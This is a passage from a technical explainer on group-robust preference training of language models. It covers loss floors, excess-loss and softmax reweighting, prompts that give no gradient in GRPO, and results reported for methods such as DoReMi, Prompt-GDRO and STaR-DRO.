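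Changing the KL strength β doesn't restore the effect of reweighting. In IPO, β only changes the target margin, and in DPO it only rescales a margin that grows without limit anyway when the policy can fit every label.

But the results require a policy that can fit every pair. When A and B prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, the features of A's pair are the negative of B's, so they are not linearly independent. No policy can fit both labels, however many parameters it has, and the final margin is still w_A − w_B. The weights therefore still have an effect when groups directly disagree, but they may lose it when the groups are tasks with different prompts or when the prompt names the group.

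Developers also usually fine-tune pretrained language models for a small, fixed number of passes, as Sagawa and colleagues note, so many runs probably end while the weights still matter. The AdamW optimizer is another difference. It rescales each parameter's step separately, so the argument that every update is a combination of the training features no longer holds. Byrd and Lipton nevertheless saw the effect of the weights fade with the closely related Adam optimizer.

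The proof is also less complete for a whole network trained with DPO. Zhai and colleagues can treat a very wide network as nearly linear only while its parameters stay close to their starting values, and this condition fails when unpenalised logistic loss drives the parameters towards infinity. Overall, the theory gives good reason to expect the weights to lose their effect in long runs over separate tasks, but much less reason to expect this in short runs over groups that disagree.

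### Policies that know the group

Including the group's name in the prompt, x_g, removes direct conflicts between groups, which eliminates much of the need for weights. Ramesh and colleagues prove this in Lemma 4 for a policy whose answers can vary independently for every prompt and group. They maximise the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty, for the group where it is lowest.

Let π* be the standard solution from the first section, proportional to π_ref(y|x_g) · exp(r(x_g, y)/β), and let Z(x_g) be the factor that makes its probabilities sum to one. For each group, the objective can be rewritten as

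β · E[log Z(x_g)] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π*)].

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and π* makes it zero for all groups at once. No other policy can do better for any group, so π* is optimal for the average, for the worst group and for any weights in between.

The worst-group objective can have solutions other than π*, because a group above the minimum could score slightly lower without changing the minimum. If every group has a positive weight, π* is the only solution.

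In the two-group example, a policy that takes the group as an input removes the conflict between A and B. It reduces A's loss to 0 and B's to c, which is the lowest loss B can reach, so B remains worst-off whenever c is above zero.

Under these conditions, weights can matter only when data, capacity or training time is limited. The main synthetic experiments of Ramesh and colleagues illustrate the effect of limited capacity. The policy takes the group as an input, but it uses the same four parameters for both groups. The best values are (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other. The features are also swapped between the groups, and working through the published formulas shows that the two swaps cancel. The two groups therefore assign the same reward to any given answer in any given situation. An unrestricted policy could serve them equally well, and they compete only because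 they share the four parameters.

Ramesh and colleagues also say that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and about equally hard to learn.

### Prompts that give no gradient

In reinforcement learning, raising a group's weight can have no effect on the policy because the group's prompts produce no training signal. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training, whatever its group's weight.

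If each answer is simply right or wrong and the model is right with probability p, a set of G answers contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Sets of 8 with both kinds | Sets of 72 with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 51% |
| 18.3% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 98% |

The first and third rows use success rates from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which tested a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Given only a format instruction, the model was right 0.08% of the time, although 63% of its answers had the correct format. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its success rate to 18.3%. This made sets of eight answers over 100 times more likely to produce a useful gradient, which no group weight could have done.

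A KL penalty still acts on prompts that give no other signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a model's 512 answers were all right or all wrong. When the researchers trained on these problems alone, the KL penalty dominated the updates. If the penalty is part of each group's objective, raising the weight of a group with many such prompts may therefore mainly keep the policy near the reference model.

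Uneven rates of useless prompts also distort the weights. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the first task's prompts give a gradient and only 20% of the second's do. The first task then supplies 80% of the useful prompts. In general, if a_k is the share of task k's prompts that give a gradient, the task's actual share of the training signal is

w_k · a_k / Σ_j w_j · a_j.

*Multi-Task GRPO* measured this mismatch in the three-puzzle experiment. With reweighting alone, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts. By the formula above, an ARC prompt was roughly a fifth as likely to give a gradient as a prompt from the other two tasks.

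The paper's ratio-preserving sampler corrects this in four steps:

1. Use the task weights to draw the number of useful prompts that each task should supply.
2. Generate answers to more prompts than needed, with extra prompts from tasks where many have recently given no gradient.
3. Discard the prompts whose answers all earned the same reward.
4. Repeat for any task that is still short, until every task has its number or a fixed limit on attempts runs out.

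To test the sampler, the researchers removed the requirement that each task meet its share but kept the filtering and resampling.

| ARC puzzles | Average weight | Share of useful prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the requirement | 0.63 | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| With the requirement | 0.43 | 0.43 | 64.8% |

Without the requirement, the feedback loop raised ARC's weight to make up for the missing prompts, but not by enough. A developer looking only at the weights would have thought ARC was getting far more attention than it was. The sampler made each step about 10% slower than DAPO, which only filters prompts.

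The sampler can't create a signal for problems the model never solves. It fills a task's share with prompts that do give a gradient, so the task's hardest problems may still contribute nothing. Difficulty bins have the same weakness. Panaganti and colleagues multiply the advantages by their weights, which has no effect where the advantages are zero.

One approach is to prevent success rates from reaching zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxRL, which gives harder prompts more influence as long as the model can sometimes solve them. In tests on mazes and GSM8K, MaxRL kept at least one correct answer on a larger share of prompts than GRPO did. But MaxRL still gets no gradient from a prompt when every sampled answer is wrong.

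*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares four ways to learn from prompts where all of the model's answers are wrong. Two of them adjust the loss using the model's own uncertainty or confidence, and they scored close to the GRPO baseline. The other two add a stronger model's solutions to the training loss, and they beat the baseline on image questions but did worse on text and video. The paper's own method puts the stronger model's help in the prompt instead, and it scored higher than all four. Like the worked examples for GSM8K, this method changes the model's answers so that some of them earn a reward.

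### Training on the group alone

A developer can often tell these causes apart by training a separate model on the worst-scoring group alone and comparing it with the jointly trained model on held-out data from every group. Both should start from the same model and use the same settings.

| The group's result when trained alone | Other groups under that model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as in joint training | Any result | High loss floor, or too little training signal |
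| Much better | Much worse | Conflict or limited capacity |
| Much better | About the same | Too little effective weight, or too little joint training |

In the two-group example, training on B alone raises A's loss to 4. If B's floor c is 6, B still has the higher loss, so no weighting can bring the worst loss below 6. If c is 2, A has the higher loss, so an intermediate weighting can give a lower worst loss than training on either group alone.

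Training on the group alone gives only an estimate of its floor. A small group may do worse alone than in joint training, because the model no longer learns from the other groups' data. Stopping at the best held-out score reduces overfitting but doesn't replace the missing data. With only 60 held-out pairs, a difference of a few points may also be noise.

In reinforcement learning, a run can make no progress even when the floor is low. The model in the GSM8K test would have learned almost nothing under its first prompt, however long it trained. The developer should first check how many prompts give a gradient, and then try more answers per prompt or worked examples. If the group improves when trained alone but not in joint training, despite a large weight, its share of the prompts that give a gradient may be too small.

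A second comparison tests whether the weights affect the model at all. The developer trains one model with most of the weight on the group and another with little, then measures how often their predictions agree on held-out data. If they agree as often as two models that differ only in their random seed, the weights have no detectable effect, as in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs.

### The highest loss and the lowest welfare

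The group with the highest training loss is not necessarily the one the policy serves worst. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that minimising the largest loss doesn't control how far each group is from its own best result. In the two-group example with c = 6, which is an extreme case, the worst-group solution gives B its lowest achievable loss, while A has a loss of 4 and could reach 0.

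Even a group's distance from its floor doesn't show how much its members care. Suppose people in one group rate two answers at 0.80 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people in another group rate two answers to a different prompt at 0 and 1. If choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a difference of 1 makes people choose the higher-rated answer 98% of the time, the first group splits almost evenly. The policy reproduces that split exactly but gives the second group its preferred answer 70% of the time. The table assumes DPO with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often.

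| Group | DPO loss | Average rating of the answers received |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Strong preference | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Multiplicative weights would shift training towards the first group, which is already better off and has almost nothing to gain.

Comparisons can completely hide how strong preferences are. Brodkey and colleagues use a construction from earlier work in which a few people care a great deal about one answer and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives. With the same choice model, suppose 17% of a group rate one answer at 1 and the others at 0, while 83% rate that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits evenly, even though the first answer gives the group about twice as much welfare, with an average rating of 0.170 compared with 0.083 for the others.

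Brodkey and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion. For each group, they divide the average welfare under the best fixed mix of answers by the average welfare under the trained policy. A value of 1 means that the policy does as well as that mix, and a value of 2 means that it provides half the welfare. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1)

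in every case when it sees one comparison per person, where b measures how reliably people choose the answer they rate higher. The limit is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.07 at b = 4, the value in the examples above. More reliable choices make the limit worse because a person with a slight preference then chooses almost as consistently as one with a strong preference.

Their own method trains a policy that takes a user's group memberships as input and is meant to do well by each group's own standard. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups and one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group.

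| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Their method, with groups | 1.08 |
| Their method, without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback, one policy for everyone | 1.28 |
| Serving the four coffees equally often | 1.12 |

Learning one policy for everyone left the worst-off group further from its best result than serving coffees at random did. The difference between the first two rows comes from knowing the groups. The experiment involved no language model and no method that minimises the largest loss, so it doesn't show how well such methods protect welfare.

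Distortion also doesn't measure the welfare lost when a policy can't tell a group's members apart. Suppose half of a group rates answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half does the opposite. Every fixed mix of the two answers gives an average welfare of 0.5, so the distortion is always 1, even though a policy that could tell the two halves apart would give everyone a welfare of 1.

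## Ways to steady the loop

Some remedies change the score used to set the group weights, so that a group no longer gains weight just because its loss has a high floor. Others limit how far or how fast the weights move, as do the optimistic updates and improvement-aware weights described earlier. Nearly all of them have a drawback, usually slower training or weaker protection for the worst-off group.

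### Subtracting the loss floor

A group's excess loss is its loss minus its loss floor. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest excess loss instead of the largest loss. (They call the excess "regret", but it compares models on one group, not choices over a training run.) With floor F_g for group g, the multiplicative update becomes

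w_g ← w_g · exp(η · (L_g − F_g)), rescaled to sum to one.

The policy step stays the same for any given weights, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a gradient.

In the two-group example with c = 2, A's floor is 0 and B's is 2. The excess losses are (t − 1)² and (t + 1)². They are equal at t = 0, where A's loss is 1 and B's is 3. B's coin-flip labels no longer affect the policy. The solution is also t = 0 at c = 6, where ordinary multiplicative weights end up entirely on B.

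Agarwal and Zhang give a small example with two groups. Every data point in one group is 0.1, while each data point in the other is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict the same number for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Excess, steady group | Excess, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
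| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The worst-group objective selects 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady group's by 0.21. Minimising the largest excess selects 0.3.

Excess loss can also be easier to learn from limited data. For squared loss and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the error in the largest excess falls as 1/n with n examples, while the corresponding error for the largest loss cannot in general fall faster than 1/√n. Much of the noise in a group's measured loss affects all models alike, so it cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's.

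The same subtraction would fix a problem with hard switching in MaxMin-RLHF, where adding 5 to every reward in one group's reward model can change which group scores lowest. If the program measures how far each group's reward falls below the best that group could get, the 5 cancels. Subtraction would not remove a difference in scale between the reward models.

Agarwal and Zhang also show that minimising the largest excess loss can lead to a poor compromise. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. A third model reaches 0 on the first group but 1 on the second, so the lowest losses on the two groups are 0 and 0.4. The largest excess over these is 0.5 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. Minimising the largest excess therefore selects the first model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower on the first group and is 0.5 higher on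 the second. Minimising the worst-group loss selects the second model, which they call arguably the right choice.

Whether to subtract a floor therefore depends on its cause. Extra weight can't help a group whose floor comes from careless clicks, and it harms the other groups. But if the floor comes from the limits of a small model, the group really is badly served, and subtracting the floor hides this.

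### Errors in the estimated floor

A developer has to estimate the floors, and errors in the estimates move the policy. If the estimate for B is too high by e, the solution in the two-group example moves from t = 0 to t = e/4. With c = 2 and e = 1, B's loss rises from 3 to 3.56 and A's falls from 1 to 0.56. If the developer wrongly sets B's floor to 0, the solution returns to t = −0.5, its value without the correction.

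Training a model on a small group alone, as in the comparison described earlier, tends to overestimate the floor, which reduces the group's weight. If the developer measures the loss on the training pairs instead, memorisation makes the estimate too low, which increases the weight.

For IPO, repeated labels give an easier way to estimate the floor that label noise puts on the loss. If annotators choose the less popular answer on a share ε of their labels for a pair, two labels disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). With a target margin of 1, the floor is 4ε(1 − ε), twice the disagreement rate. If two annotators from the same group disagree 32% of the time, the floor is 0.64. With 300 doubly labelled pairs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.05.

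This method needs no extra training run, but it leaves out any part of the floor that comes from the model's limits. It also treats lasting disagreement within the group as error. A later paper, *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), is about algorithms for minimising the largest excess loss using random samples.

### A reference model in place of the floor

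Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replace the floors with the losses of a reference model. Their groups are sources of pretraining text, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so the evidence comes from an earlier stage than preference training. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO. On each token (a word or part of a word), subtract the reference model's loss from the new model's, and count negative differences as zero.
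3. Average these differences for each source and update the weights multiplicatively, with a weight step of 1. Then mix in 0.1% of equal weights.
4. Average the weights over the whole run, and train a full-size model on data sampled in those fixed proportions.

The last step keeps the average weights and discards the model trained alongside them. The final run has fixed weights, so it can't oscillate even if the weights swung widely in the small run. This works when the losses are curved. In the two-group example, average weights of 1/4 and 3/4 lead the policy to t = −0.5. But with the straight-line losses 1 − 2t and 1 + 2t from the section on oscillation, equal weights give every value of t the same weighted loss, so the average weights don't determine the policy.

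Xie and colleagues applied the method to the Pile, a public dataset with 22 sources, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the new mixture. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and the model reached the default's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

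The new model also predicted held-out text better for all 22 sources, including those with less weight. One hypothesis in the paper is that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, and that training on the rest helps every source. Groups that want opposite answers to the same prompt can't all gain this way.

The weights were less stable than the results. With a 1-billion-parameter model in the small run, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight. On a second dataset, with eight sources, the first round of weights did about as well as equal weights. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model on the first round's mixture and repeated the procedure. The second round's weights matched those that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

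Counting negative differences as zero can make noise look like excess loss. If the new model is better than the reference by 0.5 on half of a source's tokens and worse by 0.5 on the other half, the average difference is zero, but the score is 0.25. A source with more variable differences therefore gains weight even when the model matches the reference on average.

A more serious objection is that measuring each group's loss against a reference model's can hide the neglect of a group. Suppose a developer trains the reference on pooled data in the two-group example with c = 2, and 90% of the pairs come from A. The reference then has t = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 for A and 5.24 for B. Both groups have zero excess loss at t = 0.8, and any change would give one of them a positive excess. Minimising the largest excess therefore reproduces the reference policy and leaves B's loss at 5.24.

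The same thing happens with any reference trained on a weighted mixture of the two groups. Training a separate reference on each group avoids it, since the model trained on B alone has a loss of 2 and the solution returns to t = 0. This requires one extra training run per group, and small groups have little data for it. A shared reference is reasonable for text sources, which rarely conflict, but poor for annotators who disagree.

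### From the maximum to a softmax

Subtracting floors does not prevent weight collapse when some other persistent gap separates the groups. An entropy bonus counteracts it, because the objective for the weights is then no longer linear. The weights now maximise

Σ w_g · L_g + H(w)/η, where H(w) = −Σ w_g · ln w_g.

The entropy H is largest when all the weights are equal, and η sets how little it counts. At the maximum, raising any weight slightly must have the same effect, apart from the requirement that the weights sum to one. The derivative L_g − (ln w_g + 1)/η is therefore the same for every group, which gives

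w_g = exp(η · L_g) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(η · L_j).

This formula is called a softmax. To find the value of the maximum, substitute ln w_g = η · L_g − ln Z into the entropy. The weighted losses cancel, leaving

(1/η) · ln Σ exp(η · L_g),

a function known as log-sum-exp. For K groups, the sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most K times that term. The function therefore lies between the largest group loss and the largest group loss plus ln K/η. A policy that minimises it has a worst-group loss within ln K/η of the lowest achievable.

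Panaganti and colleagues use this result to explain their method, described below. The formula resembles multiplicative weights but uses the current losses instead of their running sum. The softmax weights therefore stay unequal only while the losses differ, so the policy stops short of the worst-group solution. The table shows where the policy settles in the two-group example with c = 2.

| η | t | Loss of A | Loss of B | Guaranteed limit on the error, ln 2/η |
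|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 1.77 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | −0.45 | 2.11 | 2.30 | 0.14 |
| 20 | −0.49 | 2.21 | 2.26 | 0.03 |
| Worst-group solution | −0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | |

The error is well within the guarantee in each case. A higher η brings the result closer to the solution but makes the weights more sensitive to noise. At η = 20, an error of 0.1 in the measured gap between two losses changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 7.4.

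Softmax weights are most useful when the losses can't become equal. With c = 6 and η = 1, A keeps about 7% of the weight. Compared with full collapse, this lowers A's loss from 4 to 3.45 and raises B's from 6 to 6.02. The right η depends on the loss scale, just as the weight step does.

### Minimum weights and the χ blend

A simpler limit is to mix a share u of equal weights into the group weights, so that none of K groups falls below u/K. With DoReMi's u of 0.1%, each of 22 sources keeps at least about 0.005% of the total weight. That is too little to train on, but it limits how long a neglected group takes to recover. If the step size for the weights times the loss gap is 0.1, a group at that minimum needs about 100 multiplicative updates to reach half the total weight. Without a minimum, a group whose weight had fallen to one in a billion would need about 200.

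Ramesh and colleagues describe a much stronger mixture as an option for group-robust preference optimization. Their objective blends the average and the worst-group loss:

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g · L_g + χ · max over g of L_g.

Each group's actual weight is (1 − χ) · μ_g + χ · w_g, where μ_g is a fixed base weight and w_g still follows the scores. Setting χ to 0 trains on the average across groups, and setting it to 1 trains on the worst group. With five groups, equal base weights and χ = 0.5, every group keeps at least 10% of the weight and none can have more than 60%.

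In the two-group example with equal base weights and c = 2, the average loss is t² + 2, and B's loss is larger than A's when t is above −0.5. Setting the derivative of the blend to zero gives t = −χ. As χ rises, the policy moves steadily towards the worst-group solution and reaches it at χ = 0.5, so higher values have no further effect. With c = 6, t = −χ holds up to χ = 1. At χ = 0.5, A's loss is 2.25 and B's is 6.25.

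The same setting therefore gives a full correction in one dataset and half a correction in another. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work. A developer could train with several values and compare the group losses, though this requires a separate run for each value. The next section covers other methods, which adapt how they combine the scores of different annotator groups.

### Slower weights

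A moving average reduces noise in the scores. After each measurement, the program updates a stored score,

S_g ← (1 − b) · S_g + b · L_g,

where b sets how fast old measurements fade. If the errors are independent, averaging multiplies their standard deviation by √(b/(2 − b)). At b = 0.12, the value in Panaganti and colleagues, noise falls to a quarter.

The drawback of the moving average is delay, because the measurements in it are about seven steps old. In the two-group example with c = 0, a policy step of 0.1 and both updates using old values, the moving average lowers the stability limit on the weight step from 0.5 to about 0.15. A developer who smooths the scores to steady the weights may therefore have to reduce the weight step as well.

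Combining the moving average with softmax weights avoids this problem, because the program no longer adds up all past losses. In the same example, each step then shrinks the swings to 84% of their previous size for any η between about 0.04 and 70. However, this method still leaves the gap in the losses described above.

Shrinking the weight step during training also reduces noise, but the policy step matters too. In the c = 0 example, a weight step of 0.02 and a policy step of 0.1 give a smooth approach to balance. One cut under the schedule of Ramesh and colleagues would reduce both steps to 0.01, and the policy would start to swing. Dividing both steps by ten instead would keep the approach smooth.

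If the weight step shrinks too early, the weights can stop changing before they reach the right values. Suppose the step starts at 0.001 and halves every 1,000 steps. The steps then never add up to more than 2, however long training lasts. If one group's loss stays 1 above another's, the ratio of their weights can never exceed e², or about 7.4. A step that falls as 1/√T has no such limit.

### Prompt-GDRO

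Panaganti and colleagues combine several of these limits in Prompt-GDRO, the method behind the difficulty bins described earlier. It uses GRPO with ten bins and works as follows:

1. For each problem, record whether at least one sampled answer was right, and average this record over recent visits. The first bin holds problems with an average below 10%, the next those from 10% to 20%, and so on.
2. Move a problem to another bin only when its average passes the boundary by a set margin. With a margin of two points, for example, a problem in the 20–30% bin moves up at 32%, not at 30%. This rule, called hysteresis, stops problems near a boundary from flipping between bins.
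3. Compute each bin's average loss in the current batch and add it to a moving average, with b = 0.12.
4. Clip the resulting score to a fixed range and calculate a multiplier, exp(0.65 × score), with a maximum of 15.
5. Multiply the advantages of all answers in the bin by this number, which changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages them.

The method also mixes 1% of equal weights into the bin probabilities. But step 5 uses the multipliers from before the mixing, so this safeguard has no effect on the policy in the published formulas.

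The published settings also divide the average loss in step 3 by the bin's share of the batch. That correction makes sense when a program updates a bin only occasionally and adds up the results. Applying it to an average can favour rare bins too much. If two bins had the same positive loss, one with 5% of the batch would get ten times the score of one with 50%.

The bins can lag well behind the model. With 14,100 problems and 256 per batch, each problem comes up about once every 55 steps, so an average over eight visits spans about 440 steps.

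Panaganti and colleagues tested the weighting separately on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on the worst group when it gives one answer per problem.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Groups with substantial weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% | |
| Group DRO with fixed classes | 37.7% | About 12 |
| Prompt-GDRO | 39.6% | About 24 |

Reweighting alone accounts for 3.8 of the 5.7 points gained. The remaining 1.9 points are consistent with smoothing keeping noise from concentrating the weights, but that is a small difference for a worst-group score. If the worst group had 100 test problems, the standard error would be about five points.

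In the main experiments, the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model and measured how often at least one of eight answers was right. Prompt-GDRO raised this rate from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures are averages over six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether the worst-off bin gained.

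Late in training, the weights were highest for bins with success rates of 60% to 90%, not for the hardest problems. This may be because the weights depend on the loss. GRPO's advantages average zero for each prompt, so the loss just after sampling is close to zero apart from the KL penalty, whether or not the model solved the problem. Any larger differences in loss must come from later changes in the policy. Panaganti and colleagues describe the result as training at the edge of what the model can learn. That may be more useful than a worst-group objective, but it is a different aim.

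The same paper includes a way to reduce gradient noise without changing the weights. Rollout-GDRO samples between two and twelve answers per problem, depending on the bin, with an average of four. If a bin's gradient variance is v with one answer, the ideal number of answers is proportional to √v. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, this means two and six answers instead of four each, which cuts the average variance from 1.25 to 1. Rollout-GDRO raised the benchmark results about as much as Prompt-GDRO, to 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%.

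Both methods add bookkeeping, which lengthens the stage that computes the advantages. In the middle-sized model's runs, this stage took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, compared with 0.04 with GRPO.

### STaR-DRO

*STaR-DRO* starts from the complaint that group DRO reacts to single batches and takes weight away from easier groups. Its experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model reads messages between patients and clinicians, labels each part with one of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and quotes the supporting text. The codes are the groups. The method works as follows:

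1. Keep a moving average of each group's loss. A group that is missing from a batch keeps its old value.
2. Divide the scores of the groups in the batch by their average, so that 1 means average difficulty.
3. Update the group weights with a rule that can set some of them to exactly zero.
4. Convert the weights into loss multipliers between 1 and a ceiling U.

The rule in step 3 replaces the entropy behind multiplicative weights with a related measure, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis. If r_g is the relative loss from step 2 and a is a number above 1, the new weight is

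w_g ← (w_g^(a−1) + (a − 1) · η · r_g − λ)^(1/(a−1)),

where the program sets negative brackets to zero and chooses λ so that the weights sum to one. The rule approaches multiplicative weights as a approaches 1. The paper uses values from 1.1 to 1.3, but a = 2 is easier to follow. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have relative losses of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4. With η = 0.5, their weights are 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03 after one update, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0 after two.

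A zero weight doesn't stop training on the group, because step 4 only adds emphasis. For K groups, it computes

x_g = (K · w_g − 1)/(K − 1), with negative values set to zero,

and gives the group the multiplier 1 + (U − 1) · x_g^0.75. With U = 15, the three weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 become multipliers of 11.7, 1 and 1.

The paper presents this as a way to help hard groups without suppressing easy ones, but the easy groups still lose influence because the training loss divides by the sum of the multipliers. If the three groups are equally common in the batch, the hardest one has 85% of the objective and each of the others has 7%. The ceiling does guarantee the easy groups a minimum share.

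The table shows the F1 scores of four Llama models that assigned the codes. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of correct codes a model found with the share of its predicted codes that were correct.

| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

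STaR-DRO beat group DRO at every model size, but it improved on ordinary fine-tuning only for the three larger models, by one to two points. On the largest model, it also lowered the validation loss for all nine codes.

The researchers then removed one part at a time from the 3-billion-parameter version.

| Version | Change in F1 from ordinary fine-tuning | Average group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0.328 |
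| Group DRO | −2.1 | 0.301 |
| Full STaR-DRO | +1.1 | 0.293 |
| Without bounded multipliers | −0.6 | 0.310 |
| Without the moving average | +0.1 | 0.310 |
| Without relative losses | +0.3 | 0.319 |

Removing the bounded multipliers reduced accuracy the most, while removing the relative losses raised the average group loss the most. Group DRO lowered the group losses but made the codes less accurate, so a developer should check both the loss and the score that matters in use.

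The two largest final weights, about 25% each, belonged to the two most common codes, which make up more than 65% of the labels. These codes may have been hard, since common codes had a higher average loss than rare ones under ordinary fine-tuning. But step 3 increases a group's weight only when the group is in the batch, and then by about the average amount. Common groups can therefore gain weight just by appearing more often, especially with the batches of three examples used here. The multiplier N/N_g in group-robust preference optimization prevents this kind of bias.

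The update size also had to fall within a limited range. Aggressive settings put more than 94% of the weight on two codes, and cautious ones left every code between 9% and 11%, close to equal weights. The paper suggests making (a − 1) · η inversely proportional to the number of groups. It also recommends starting to reweight only after the first pass through the data, because early losses are poor predictors of which groups will stay hard. The paper proposes using the method for preference training, but its experiments don't test this.

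### Faults, remedies and costs

| Fault | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A high loss floor attracts weight | Excess loss, with a floor for each group | Extra labels or training runs; errors in the floors move the policy |
| Separate floors are too expensive | Excess loss against one shared reference model | Groups that the reference neglects stay neglected |
| Nearly all the weight rests on one group | Softmax weights or the χ blend | The worst-off group may gain less |
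| A neglected group recovers slowly | A small share of equal weights | Very little, but the group still gets almost no training in the meantime |
| Noisy scores move the weights | Moving averages | Delay, which can cause oscillation |
| A few examples dominate the updates | A ceiling on the multipliers | Less help for groups that need a large weight |
| Gradients are noisy in some groups | More sampled answers for those groups | Fewer answers for the others, or more computation |
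| Weights and policy swing | A smaller weight step | Slower correction; weights can freeze too early |
| Weights and policy swing | Optimistic updates | More sensitivity to noise and delay |
| The weights never settle | Averaging the weights and training again | A second training run |
| Problems flip between difficulty bins | Hysteresis | Some problems stay in outdated bins |

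## What has been measured in preference-trained language models

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, speech models, simulated robots and reasoning tasks. Fewer experiments train a language model on several groups' preferences, and most of those report final scores, not how the group weights changed during training.

### Synthetic groups that agree and disagree

Ramesh and colleagues first tested group-robust preference optimization without a language model. Their policy chose among eight actions in a situation described by two numbers, and learned from 300 preference pairs split between two groups. They compared ordinary DPO and IPO, versions that weight each group by the inverse of its size, and the group-robust versions, averaging the results over 20 random seeds.

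When the groups differed only in size, with 20% and 80% of the data, the fixed inverse-size weights did nearly as well as the responsive ones, and in one version of this test the two gave identical results for IPO. The responsive weights had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

In the main version of these experiments, the two groups assign the same reward to every action, as the section on groups that stay worst-off explained. Another version contains real disagreement. Its features don't depend on the group, so the policy can't tell the groups apart. In the situation (0.25, 0.25), the published formulas give these rewards:

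| | Lowest-numbered action | Highest-numbered action |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Second group | 5.7 | 8.7 |

The first group's favourite of the eight actions is the lowest-numbered one, and the second group's is the highest-numbered one.

In the synthetic test that most resembles annotators who want opposite answers, group-robust IPO overfitted when the groups also differed in difficulty. It chose worse answers than ordinary IPO despite a lower worst-group loss. Part of the reason may be that the measure of answer quality considers only the action the policy rates highest. A compromise policy that is almost neutral between two actions can have a low loss and still rank the wrong one first.

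### Five countries and Gemma-2B

The language-model experiment uses Gemma-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and the five-country survey data from the earlier sections. Each prompt names the country and lists the possible answers, and the model replies with one letter. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each country's most popular answers, then trained it with either ordinary or group-robust IPO and averaged the results over five seeds.

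The group-robust version had a lower test loss on the worst group and ordered more of that group's answer pairs correctly. The five groups' losses also ended closer together. The paper shows these results only in plots, without exact numbers.

It also plots the group weights during training, which rose for groups 2 and 5 and fell for the other three. Those two groups had the lowest accuracy before preference training, so the weights moved in the intended direction. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, they are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five and Egypt has more than a fifth of the total, so inverse-size weights would have reduced the influence of both. That would support the argument that groups differ in difficulty as well as size.

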